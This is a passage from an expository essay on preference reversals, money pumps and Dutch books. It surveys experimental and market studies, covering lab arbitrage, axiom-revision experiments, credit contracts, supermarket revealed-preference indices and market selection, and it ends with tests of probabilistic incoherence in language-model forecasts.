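Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, notes that the pattern may mean the person has cyclic preferences, or that the way the experimenter asks the question changes the answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic favoured the second kind of explanation. They thought people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards. The student would have started at 1,600 points for A and 400 for B, so he would have overpriced A if he didn't adjust far enough. Cox and Grether (1993), in *The Preference Reversal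 Phenomenon*, found fewer reversals with choice tasks than with pricing tasks, which also suggests that pricing causes many of the reversals.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) hoping to discredit the finding, or at least its relevance to economics. In the first experiment, people who chose the safer bet priced the other one higher 56% of the time when nothing was at stake, and 70% of the time when they played for real money. Paying people for good decisions was therefore not enough to make them consistent. But nobody traded on the inconsistency, so it never cost these subjects money.

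### What happens when someone takes the money?

In *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) exploited their subjects' inconsistent preferences by buying and selling bets at the prices the subjects had stated. Lichtenstein did the same in the interview, but these trades were real. The reversals became smaller in money terms but remained almost as frequent.

That is a partial repair. The loss on each cycle of the money pump is roughly the gap between the two prices. If the student had lowered his price for A from 550 to 450 points, he would have lost 49 points per cycle instead of 149. His preferences would still have conflicted, and a patient trader could have taken the same total by repeating the cycle about three times as many times. Repairs that only weaken a preference were found earlier to have the same problem.

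Chu and Chu (1990) got a stronger result in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*. When they exploited reversals in a simpler setting, a few losing transactions eliminated most of the reversals. The simplicity probably matters because a person who repeatedly sees the same two bets can tell which prices led to a loss more easily than someone with dozens of bets.

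Neither result shows whether the subjects brought their values into line with their choices or learned only that this experimenter would punish a high price for the long shot. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, tested this by exposing people to market-like discipline in one setting and looking at the values they gave in another, where nobody was exploiting them. The improvement carried over, even when the second setting involved hypothetical choices and lotteries over environmental goods.

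This is the best evidence here that exploitation can lead people to do more than refuse a bad trade, because in the second setting there was no trade to refuse and no market price to copy. Cherry and colleagues also observed that people became consistent by lowering the values they stated for the lotteries, which is the repair the student resisted. Lowering those values makes sense if Lichtenstein and Slovic were right that people overprice long shots.

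People might instead have picked up a habit of naming lower prices, which would remove many reversals whether or not the new prices were closer to what they wanted. In that case, they would also lower their prices for bets they had already priced consistently, whereas people who had corrected a mistake would leave those prices alone.

People may not need to be exploited to correct inconsistent preferences. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* reports that answers about hypothetical gambles don't fit the idea that people have stable preferences and make random errors. But when the experimenters played the gambles out so that subjects could see the results, the answers did fit, even if nobody received any money. The suggested reason is that subjects could keep score. An agent could likewise play out its own bets in simulation before it traded, instead of learning by losing money.

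A lesson that depends on a money pump may also be a rare one. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, point out that part of the evidence for anomalies fading with experience comes from money-pump experiments, and that people seldom meet this kind of exploitation in everyday markets. (The next section discusses what ordinary markets do to inconsistent traders.)

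### Explaining the axiom

The statistician Leonard Savage was one of the first people to repair a preference after someone pointed out a conflict. When Maurice Allais put his lottery problem to him in Paris in 1952, Savage made the inconsistent pair of choices described earlier. He later changed his mind and wrote that he had "corrected an error", though Allais did not think the original choices were a mistake.

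In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed several axioms with business executives who had violated them. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, say this early work suggested that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct violations of it. But they note that such studies used small samples and weak or no incentives, and that the experimenter could guide people towards the approved answer.

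Paul Slovic and Tversky removed that bias in 1974 by presenting arguments for both sides. They gave 29 people Allais's problem with hypothetical prizes. Those who had broken Savage's principle read an argument for following it, and those who had followed it read an argument for Allais's choices. When they all chose again, the most common pattern was still to break the principle.

A later repeat with 147 subjects and real payments shows how this can happen. At first, 60 people broke the principle, and 32 of them switched to following it after reading Savage's argument. But 33 of the 87 who had followed it switched to breaking it after reading Allais's argument, so the number who broke it barely changed, from 60 to 61. The violations also became more systematic. They were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and the opposite one before the arguments, but afterwards 50 of the 61 followed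 Allais's. An agent that revised its preferences whenever it met a good argument would face the same problem, because the result would depend on which argument it heard.

### Revising the choice or the axiom

These experiments leave out one possibility, which is that people may want to follow an axiom in general and still break it in particular cases. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, measured both. Their 110 subjects, mostly students at Ohio State University, went through three stages:

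1. They saw six axioms as simple rules and said whether they wanted each rule to choose lotteries for them or would rather choose for themselves. Their answers could affect what they were paid.
2. They chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to produce violations.
3. They saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

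Nielsen and Rehbeck paired each axiom with a "control" rule that was its opposite, to check that people weren't just agreeing with whatever they read. The opposite of transitivity, for example, said that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Subjects selected the real axioms about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10%.

Wanting to follow an axiom didn't help people do so. Those who had selected an axiom broke it 30% of the time and the others broke it 24% of the time, but the difference wasn't significant. The table shows what people did about the conflicts. The rows don't add up to 100% because a few people did something else, such as changing their choices in a way that still broke the axiom.

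| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice each time | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore options you wouldn't pick | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a part that both lotteries share, whatever it is | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Never take a lottery with worse chances | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
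| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| The six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

Overall, people changed their choices far more often than they gave up the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards, though they do not claim that all are. This is encouraging for reactive repair because it suggests people can find a fault once they see the whole conflict on one screen.

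But people left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved. Tiredness may explain some of this. In a version where people had to pay $1 to make their own choice, they left 33% of conflicts alone at the first chance to revise and 65% at the last. If people treat repair as a chore, they will stop before they have finished. A program wouldn't get tired, but its repairs would still require computation, as the earlier section on computation showed.

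Another difficulty is that people may change a choice to fit a rule out of a kind of obedience. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online study of the independence axiom with 500 people. When participants' choices conflicted with the axiom, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time. They did so equally often when their choices conflicted with the axiom's nonsensical opposite. People with below-average scores on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices (36%) as to drop the axiom (17%), while those with above-average scores did each about equally often. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that some people may use the axiom to settle choices they found difficult. This resembles copying a market price, because the person adopts an outside answer without necessarily finding anything wrong with their own.

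### Two studies from 2026 that seem to disagree

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the original data one axiom at a time. The pooled figures give some axioms much more weight than others. For example, the rule against taking a lottery with worse chances accounts for 194 of the 468 conflicts. After correcting for this imbalance and for the dependence between answers from the same person, they found that people favoured the axiom over its opposite only for transitivity and the rule about ignoring options you wouldn't pick.

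They then tested the second of these rules on 451 new subjects online. People who had broken it changed their choices to fit in 21% of cases on average, compared with 7% for its opposite. The difference is real, but most people did not repair their choices, even though this was one of the two rules with the best evidence behind it.

Bayle and colleagues think complexity explains the pattern. Transitivity involves choices between simple lotteries, while independence requires people to think about mixtures of lotteries, so they may not recognise a violation even when someone explains it. If so, a failure to repair doesn't always mean the person rejects the axiom. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge that the rule about making the same choice each time doesn't fit this account well, because it is the simplest of the six but showed no clear effect. However, hardly anyone had selected its opposite,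 so there was little to compare it with.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reach a less favourable conclusion about the axioms. They suspected that the silly opposites had made the real axioms look better than they would have otherwise, so they left them out. They also let people revise all their choices about an axiom together, whether or not there was a conflict, and used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. The prizes in one pair depended on a random draw:

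| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. The first is better by any measure that depends only on prizes and their chances. Yet someone who takes it will get nothing if the last column comes up, and will know that they could have had €30. In an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose the second lottery. Fear of regret can similarly produce cyclic preferences, because how much a person would regret an option depends on what they compare it with.

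Herweg and colleagues studied how 237 people dealt with each of four axioms. About 59% of the cases involved no violation, and another 25% involved a violation that the researchers could clearly classify as a mistake or as intentional. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up wanting to follow the axiom and did so, and as intentional if the person ended up not wanting to follow it and still broke it. By this measure, about 70% of the clear violations were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Intentional violations also outnumbered mistakes for transitivity specifically.

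These labels probably exaggerate how deliberate people were. Someone who had never selected the axiom could click through the last stage without changing anything and count as an intentional violator. To count as having made a mistake, a person had to fix every violation of the axiom. Inertia therefore inflates the share of violations labelled intentional. The labels also don't distinguish people who didn't understand the axiom from people who had thought about it and disagreed.

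Even so, the two studies may be compatible, because they tested transitivity with different kinds of lotteries. Bayle and colleagues point out that two of the three sets Nielsen and Rehbeck used contained a clearly better option. Few people violated transitivity there, and those who did were probably not paying attention. Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries where violating it had some appeal. Most likely, people repair cycles caused by carelessness and often keep the ones they have a reason for. A designer of a reactive agent would want it to repair careless cycles automatically. Before repairing a cycle that has a reason behind it, such as avoiding regret, the agent needs to know whether it is supposed to care about that reason.

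### How bad is incoherence?

The psychologists Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig searched existing research for evidence that incoherence harms people and found little. They reported this in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, published online in 2015 and in print in 2016. Latest Thinking's summary of the work, *Does Logically Incoherent Decision-Making Really Have Negative Consequences?*, gives the example of a patient who reacts differently to a 90% success rate for an operation than to a 10% failure rate. The reaction looks incoherent because the two figures describe the same operation, but a doctor who talks about success may be hinting at a recommendation, and a patient who picks up the hint is using real information. Gigerenzer concludes that a definition of rationality should take context into account instead of relying only on mathematical consistency.

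Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked economists about the PSA test, a blood test used to screen men for prostate cancer, and found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs about it led to economic loss. They suggest that consistency matters less than accuracy when the stakes are high and people benefit from being right.

Their evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. The men's beliefs about the pros and cons of the test didn't explain whether they had taken it. If the beliefs had no effect on the decision, inconsistent beliefs couldn't have made the decision worse, and we can learn little from the result about decisions that do depend on beliefs.

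A more general reply is that people are safe partly because nobody is trying to exploit them. The student with the two bets would have lost nothing if Lichtenstein hadn't offered him the trades. Finding few victims of money pumps suggests that skilled exploiters are rare or have better uses for their time. An agent would lose this protection if it had to publish its prices or deal with traders who searched for loops in its preferences.

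Incoherent beliefs are also a disadvantage when nobody exploits them. Predd and colleagues proved that for any incoherent set of beliefs, some coherent set would be more accurate whatever happened. But the improvement can be tiny, and finding it takes effort. Gigerenzer defends simple rules of thumb because they are often fast and accurate enough to be worth some inconsistency, and the theorem doesn't contradict this.

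The laboratory results offer a different explanation for the missing harm. If people fix the conflicts that cost them money after a few losses, as Chu and Chu's subjects did, then a survey of everyday life will mostly turn up the conflicts that cost little. In that case Arkes and his colleagues would be right that the remaining incoherence is fairly harmless, but only because people had already repaired the expensive part. To test this, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and see which conflicts disappear. (Records of household purchases, which the next section covers, are one place to look.)

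## Do markets punish inconsistent preferences or shelter the people who hold them?

Competitive markets do some of both. Rival traders limit what anyone can charge a person with inconsistent preferences, which makes a money pump hard to run, but that person can still end up worse off by their own standards. In the long run, markets also move wealth from people with inaccurate beliefs to people with accurate ones, which isn't the same as punishing incoherence.

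Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives a simple example of how competition between sellers can protect people from their mistakes. Someone who thinks that eating an apple will save their life might value it at $10 million, but they will pay the ordinary price because many shops sell apples. If they think only one farm's apples will work, and the farmer knows it, the mistake becomes very expensive.

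### How competition stops the pump

Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved a general version of this in *Safety in Markets*. In a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with. They call such a series a Dutch book, although it involves goods instead of bets.

Laibson illustrates the theorem with a consumer who has three units of food for today, two for tomorrow and one for the day after. Each day, she gives every later day half the weight of the current one. So today she cares equally about tomorrow and the day after, but when tomorrow comes, she will care twice as much about it as about the day after. She doesn't foresee this change. If she eats *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ on the three days, she values the plan at ln *c*₁ + ½(ln *c*₂ + ln *c*₃) today, and at ln *c*₂ + ½ ln *c*₃ tomorrow.

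| Food for the three days | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day 1 | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the trade on day 2 | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A trader without rivals offers her the even split she wants on day 1, on terms she is barely willing to accept, and keeps 0.17 units. On day 2 she wants to eat more immediately, and the trader keeps another 0.16 units for arranging it. She ends up with less food on all three days. If several traders compete, anyone who tries to keep 0.17 units will lose her business to someone who keeps less. She therefore swaps food one for one, moving half a unit from day 2 to day 3 and back again the next day, and no trader profits even though her preferences still conflict.

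The theorem allows consumers to have any beliefs about their own future behaviour, but it assumes that traders compete and that preferences are time-separable, meaning that the value of a plan is the sum of separate values for each period. Yariv and Laibson (2004), an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, also considered transaction costs. Consumers are safe without these costs, and with them a pump is plausible only if consumers are wrong about what they will do later. Suppose each trade in the example uses up 0.05 units of food. The consumer loses this amount twice, once moving food forward and once moving it back, which leaves her with about 1.93 and 0.97 units for the last two days instead of 2 and 1. If she had foreseen the second trade, she wouldn't have made the first.

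The theorem doesn't cover the three-option cycle, because it assumes a consumer whose ranking is consistent at any one moment and changes only over time. Competition would probably still help an agent with cyclic preferences, since rival traders would undercut the $1 fee until it barely covered their costs. But an agent that never repaired the cycle would keep paying the lower fee. At one cent a swap, it would lose $3 after 300 swaps instead of three.

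A consumer can also do badly without losing any food overall. Laibson changes the starting amounts to 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units. On day 1, the consumer trades these for 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and on day 2 she trades again for 3, 2 and 1. The total is still six units, and she has more on day 1 than she started with, so the theorem holds. Yet on every day she would have preferred her original plan from that day onwards. Judged by the agent's own preferences, this is a money pump, even though no trader gains from it.

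Foresight doesn't prevent this outcome. If the consumer refused to trade on day 1, she would still trade on day 2, with a result she would like even less. She needs a contract on day 1 that stops her from trading later, which is a market version of resolute choice. Laibson notes that such a contract would have to allow for unexpected events and that a third party might help her undo it. An irreversible contract is also dangerous if she has made a mistake.

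### Lenders that break even on borrowers who lose

A competitive market can make this kind of loss larger, for example through credit contracts. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, model a borrower who repays a loan in two instalments. When she takes the loan, she cares equally about the burden of each instalment. When the first falls due, she cares less about the second than the first, and the difference is larger than she expected.

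To see what contract results, suppose that repaying *x* dollars in one period is a burden worth *x*²/200 dollars, so each extra dollar adds more to the burden than the last. Suppose also that when the first instalment is due, the borrower counts the later burden at half its size, and that lenders can raise money interest-free.

| | Borrower who foresees her impatience | What the other borrower expects | What the other borrower does |
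|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | $200 | $300 | $300 |
| First instalment | $100 | $173 | $100 |
| Second instalment | $100 | $0 | $200 |
| Loan minus total burden | $100 | $150 | $50 |

The second borrower thinks she is getting a good deal because she expects to borrow $300 and repay only $173. But the contract also lets her pay $100 when the debt is due and $200 later. She takes that option, so putting off $73 costs her $200. The lender receives $300 in total and makes no profit. Competition forces it to return its gains by lending her more, and she ends up borrowing more than she would have wanted if she had known how she would repay. A monopolist would offer the same repayment options with a smaller loan.

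In this model, the borrower gets the same contract whether she overestimates her self-control slightly or completely. She repays exactly what she borrowed, so her loss is consistent with Laibson and Yariv's theorem.

A rival lender could rescue her by refinancing the debt just before she defers it. Heidhues and Kőszegi assume that contracts are exclusive, but they argue that a fee for refinancing would have the same effect. Even without a fee, borrowers may put off looking for a better deal, or move to a new loan with the same trap.

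Real credit cards work similarly. Many charge no interest if the customer pays the whole balance within a month, but charge interest on every purchase if even $1 is left unpaid. *Present-Biased Preferences and Credit Card Borrowing* (2010) matched people's choices in paid experiments to their credit reports, and found that those who gave extra weight to immediate rewards were more likely to have card debt and had more of it. This fits the model, though such people might also borrow while correctly predicting what they will do later.

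Heidhues and Kőszegi suggest banning large penalties for deferring small repayments. Such a ban can leave borrowers better off if they aren't too naive, without requiring them to repair their preferences.

### Why rivals may not warn the customer

A competitor may not have a good reason to expose a bad deal. Laibson explains why using a model he published with Xavier Gabaix in 2006. Suppose an account costs a bank $100 to provide. Half of the customers don't notice the add-on fees and pay $90 in them, while the others avoid the fees through effort worth $20. Competition drives the opening price down to $100 − ½ × $90 = $55. Inattentive customers pay $145 in total, while attentive customers give up $75, counting the $55 price and their effort.

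Now suppose a new bank advertises the trick and offers an account with no extra fees for $100. Customers who learn from the advertisement do better by staying with the old bank and avoiding its fees, because their account then costs only $75. The new bank has paid to educate its rival's customers and gained none of them. Laibson calls this the "curse of education".

Experiments on eBay show how much sellers can profit from such inattention. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran 80 auctions with different shipping charges. Average revenue was $7.54 with free shipping and $10.14, shipping included, with a $3.99 charge. Buyers who cared only about the total would have lowered their bids by $3.99, but they lowered them by only $1.39. They put two values on the same purchase, as the agent in the 60/60 bet does, and the seller gained $2.60 without a cycle of trades.

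A market can also spread exploitation from one buyer to the next. *Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) studies people who decide whether to buy a lottery by looking at one earlier buyer and copying the purchase if it turned out well. If a lottery has a 60% chance of gaining $1 and a 40% chance of losing $10, buyers lose $3.40 on average, but 60% of newcomers will meet a winner and buy. The paper shows that this exploitation can take the form of speculative trade in an asset with no value of its own. This is a money pump only in a loose sense, because the buyers' mistake is in how they use evidence, not in their preferences, and some of them win. But it does show that people can be exploited through an ordinary market in which they trade over time.

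### How much could a trader take from real shoppers?

Supermarket records give an estimate of how exposed ordinary people are. Consider a shopper who buys bread and cheese in two weeks:

| | Price of bread | Price of cheese | What the shopper buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | 1 bread, 2 cheeses | $5 | $4 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | 2 breads, 1 cheese | $5 | $4 |

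Each week, the shopper could have saved $1 by buying the other basket, so each purchase suggests a preference for that week's basket. A trader who knew these habits could sell the shopper the chosen basket for $5 each week and buy the other for $4. After two weeks, the trader would have bought and sold the same goods and made $2.

Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011), turn this profit into an index by dividing it by what the shopper spent. If the shopper buys basket *x*ₖ at prices *p*ₖ, and the baskets form a cycle of length *n*, then:

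Money pump index = Σₖ *p*ₖ · (*x*ₖ − *x*ₖ₊₁) / Σₖ *p*ₖ · *x*ₖ, where the basket after *x*ₙ is *x*₁.

The example gives an index of $2/$10, or 20%. Echenique and colleagues examined two years of food purchases by 494 American households, grouped into 26 four-week periods. They found violations in 396 households, but the typical index was about 6%, or $12.80 at the average monthly food spending of $213. Poorer, older, smaller and less educated households had more severe violations.

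Comparing pairs of periods identified 395 of the 396 households. Searching cycles of three and four periods added only one, which suggests that the quick local checks described earlier would find most people with conflicts in this kind of data. Echenique and colleagues didn't search longer cycles, because 26 periods allow about 4.4 × 10²⁵ of them.

Some of these violations may not be real, because the records gave the shelf price and shoppers sometimes paid less by using coupons. When Echenique and colleagues allowed for errors of about that size, they couldn't rule out that every household was consistent. However, their test is biased towards that conclusion. When they assumed errors one-fifth as large, they began to reject consistency, for about 5% of the violations.

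They also simulated shoppers who divided their spending at random, and only three or four out of 494 violated the axiom. Someone who spends a random share of the budget on each product tends to buy less of a product when its price rises, as a consistent shopper also tends to do. A low count of violations is therefore weak evidence of careful choice.

The index averages over a household's violations instead of adding them up, so a trader who exploited them all could take more. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, measure what they call the total money pump, the most a trader could make from the whole record by reassigning the same baskets to different dates. Finding the best reassignment is similar to the standard problem of matching bakeries to cafés at the lowest total cost, and a computer can solve it as a linear program.

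Lanier and colleagues also show that the total equals the smallest amount the shopper must have overspent, assuming the shopper adds up the value of the baskets over time. So shoppers can lose money even if no trader exploits them. The shopper in the example spent $10 on goods that would have cost $8 in the opposite order, and the supermarket kept the difference.

The larger measure can also count reasonable behaviour as waste. Suppose someone buys one coffee for $1 just before payday and two coffees for $2 each just after. Buying two before payday and one after would have cost $4 instead of $5, so the total money pump is $1. But this person may have had more to spend after payday. The 2011 index would find no violation.

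A shopper can also be pumped because they have the wrong prices in mind. The bread-and-cheese shopper would make exactly the same choices if they were acting on the other week's prices. Lanier and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions and with enough data, a researcher can recover a shopper's true preferences if the prices the shopper has in mind follow the same overall distribution as the real ones. An agent that responded to this kind of loss by changing its preferences would leave the actual error, its beliefs about prices, uncorrected.

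### Does trading experience repair preferences?

The economist John List tested this in real markets for collectibles in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003). He gave each person one of two collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other. If people's preferences didn't depend on which item they received, about half would swap. Only about 7% of inexperienced collectors did, compared with about 47% of experienced ones. Further tests suggested that experience caused at least part of the difference. In *Neoclassical Theory versus Prospect Theory* (2004), he found a similar pattern when he offered experienced card traders everyday goods such as mugs and chocolate bars, so their willingness to swap extended to things they didn't normally trade.

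This is good evidence that markets can change how people choose, but the change doesn't necessarily make them harder to exploit. The inexperienced collectors followed status quo maintenance, so they mainly missed swaps they might have liked. Experience stops them from missing those swaps, but it also removes some of their protection against losing trades.

Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden asked in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003) whether people in repeated auctions discover what they want or just follow prices, which they called "shaping". The gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up tended to shrink over the rounds, but bids also moved towards earlier market prices. This matches the pattern in the previous section, where people copied a price without repairing a preference.

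Copying the market price can stop a money pump while the market is open, because everyone then trades at roughly the same price. It doesn't help someone value something that has no market price, and it can pull a sensible valuation towards a foolish one. Jacinto Braga, Steven Humphrey and Starmer reported in 2009 that market experience eliminated some anomalies in people's choices and created new ones. An agent that used market prices to repair its preferences would therefore need to check the results for new conflicts.

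### Who keeps their wealth in the long run?

Even if markets don't correct people, they might make their mistakes unimportant by taking away their money. Economists call this idea the market selection hypothesis. It's easiest to see with two investors who bet on a fair coin. They start with equal wealth and invest all of it on every toss, dividing it between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they assign. (This rule, called the Kelly rule, maximises the expected growth rate of wealth.)

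Suppose one investor correctly gives heads a 50% chance and the other gives it 60%. Each head multiplies the second investor's wealth relative to the first's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so one of each multiplies it by 0.96. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the second investor's relative wealth has fallen to about 13% of its starting level, and after 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, to about a billionth.

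The investor who loses here has coherent beliefs. An investor who gave 60% to heads and 60% to tails would do better. This investor has only one fortune to divide, so they would put half on each, as the accurate investor does, and keep up with the accurate investor indefinitely. The 60/60 beliefs cause a loss only if someone sells the investor tickets at 60 cents, which is unlikely in a competitive market where they cost about 50 cents.

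In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) find that only beliefs and patience determine who survives when markets are complete, meaning people can trade on every possible outcome. Other things being equal, the market favours people who update by Bayes' rule and whose initial beliefs gave the truth some chance. Among these people, survival also depends on how many quantities they have to learn.

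Patience can matter as much as coherence, though the two are unrelated. Suppose two people start with equal consumption, have accurate beliefs and value consumption logarithmically, but one discounts each year by 5% and the other by 1%. Each year, the ratio of the impatient person's consumption to the other's is multiplied by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. After 50 years, the impatient person consumes about an eighth as much as the other, although neither has made a mistake.

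Selection also depends on the market. Blume and Easley show that it can fail when markets are incomplete, because people's attitudes to risk can then affect who survives. In *Price Probabilities*, Massari (2020) notes that selection holds in several kinds of model, including one that Alvaro Sandroni published in 2000, but can fail when information is costly and unevenly spread. Writing after Sandroni, Blume and Easley found that the conditions for survival in Sandroni's paper and other earlier ones were necessary but not sufficient.

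Being less wrong doesn't always help traders survive either. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) describes a model in which a signal is positively correlated with what it predicts. In some cases, traders who believe the correlation is negative survive, while traders who correctly believe it is positive but overestimate it die out.

Incomplete markets can also shelter people, because someone who can't bet on a false belief can't lose their savings that way. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to rank markets when traders disagree, including markets with borrowing limits or transaction costs.

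Massari also identifies incoherent forecasting rules that predict about as well as Bayes' rule. One of them, normalised maximum likelihood, gives each sequence of events the highest probability that any of its models assigns to it, and then scales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose one model says a coin lands heads 80% of the time and another says 50%. For a single toss, the highest figures are 0.8 for heads and 0.5 for tails, so the rule gives heads 0.8/1.3, or about 61.5%. For two tosses, the figures are:

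| Sequence | Highest probability from either model | After scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.64 | 46.0% |
| Heads, tails | 0.25 | 18.0% |
| Tails, heads | 0.25 | 18.0% |
| Tails, tails | 0.25 | 18.0% |

The probabilities of the two sequences that begin with heads now add up to 64%. A bookmaker could buy a $1 ticket on heads from the forecaster for 61.5 cents and sell back tickets on the two sequences for 64 cents, making a sure profit of 2.5 cents. But however many tosses there are, the forecaster gives the full sequence that occurs at least half the probability that Bayes' rule would give it if it started with equal weight on both models. Massari concludes that rules like the forecaster's are rational wherever nobody can use the inconsistency for arbitrage.

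A coherent investor has an advantage over one that learns from its losses, if the coherent investor's model is right. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, compare Bayesian investors with low-regret learners, measuring regret in the logarithm of wealth. They prove that an investor survives exactly when its regret stays within a fixed amount of every competitor's. A Bayesian choosing among a finite number of models, one of them correct, has an expected regret that stays within a fixed limit. If a rival's regret grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds, it will have roughly a thousandth of the Bayesian's wealth after 1,000 rounds, even though its average regret of about 0.007 a round is excellent by the usual standard for such learners.

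The result reverses if the Bayesian's hypotheses don't include the truth. A Bayesian that considers only 60% and 70% as possible chances of heads for the fair coin will settle on 60% and lose its wealth to any low-regret learner. Tiny random errors in how it combines old beliefs with new data have the same effect. No one in this model tries to manipulate prices, so the result doesn't cover sellers like the one described earlier, who drained the learning buyer's money.

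Easley and colleagues propose an investor that follows its Bayesian beliefs while running a low-regret learner in simulation on the same data, and switches to the learner if the Bayesian strategy falls too far behind. This adds a reactive repair to a coherent design. Choosing when to switch is difficult because even correct beliefs can perform badly for a while by chance, and an investor that abandons them too soon will do worse in the long run.

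## Are language models exploitable, and does patching them work better than training them for coherence?

Language models are often exploitable, mainly because they give conflicting answers to related questions in separate conversations. Patching the answers makes them pass the consistency checks used in the patch, but they don't reliably pass others. Training against a simulated bettor has worked better in small models, as long as the training also rewarded accuracy.

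### Fourteen forecasts about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar showed 15 models a stock's returns for the previous 60 days, without naming the stock, and asked them to forecast the next day's return. The forecasts used four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise, where "large" means more than one standard deviation (roughly, a typical day's movement). Four ranges give 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, such as "a small fall" or "anything but a large rise". Each model gave a probability for each event in a separate conversation, so it couldn't see its other answers. The test covered 100 combinations of stock and date.

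The stock forecasts discussed earlier come from this test. One model gave probabilities of 40.00% for a small fall, 38.33% for a small rise, and 81.67% for a small move in either direction. The table shows the result of buying a third of a $1 ticket from the model on each of the first two events and selling it a third of a ticket on the last.

| Bettor's account, in cents | Small fall | Small rise | Large move |
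|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the tickets bought | −26.1 | −26.1 | −26.1 |
| Price of the ticket sold | +27.2 | +27.2 | +27.2 |
| Payout on the tickets bought | +33.3 | +33.3 | 0 |
| Payout on the ticket sold | −33.3 | −33.3 | 0 |
| Profit | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The total stake is $1, so the arbitrage profit is 1.1 cents per dollar. Across the 15 models, the average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. By comparison, the agent in the 60/60 bet loses 10 cents per dollar.

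The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence. Their average squared errors ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, while answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate, but of the 105 pairs of models, Andrews and Sarkar could reliably separate 101 by coherence and only 32 by accuracy.

A hundredfold difference in coherence can go with such a small difference in accuracy because incoherence may add very little error. Mistral Small's probabilities were on average 0.2 away from coherence on the worst of the 14 questions. By the accuracy theorem described earlier, moving to the nearest coherent answers would reduce its total squared error, but the guaranteed reduction could be as small as 0.2² = 0.04, or about 0.003 per question.

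Random variation explains little of the incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of the questions the same way all five times, and averaging its answers reduced the incoherence only slightly.

Irrelevant remarks had a much larger effect, and some made this model's answers about ten times as incoherent. Incoherence rose when the user mentioned having had coffee that morning or a phone battery being at 70%. It rose most when the user expressed optimism about the stock or reported a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The gut feeling probably had such a large effect because the model received the same remark with every question. If the remark pulled every answer towards 70%, the probabilities of an event and its opposite would add up to more than 100%.

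Relevant information didn't always help either. The answers became more coherent when the question included a count of past returns in each range, but less coherent when it included the company's name and a news headline.

The incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. The model could evidently make its probabilities add up when given all the events together.

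### Why separate conversations conflict

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar contrast in forecasts about politics, technology and entertainment. They tested three rules: two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability, the probabilities of all possible outcomes should add up to 100%, and a broader event should be at least as likely as a narrower one. For example, a film can't be more likely to get a review score of at least 95% than one of at least 90%. When the questions came in separate conversations, almost every combination of model and rule produced a Dutch book more than half the time. When they came in one conversation, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a Dutch book in three of 30 scenarios, and the smaller Gemma 4 31B did so in one.

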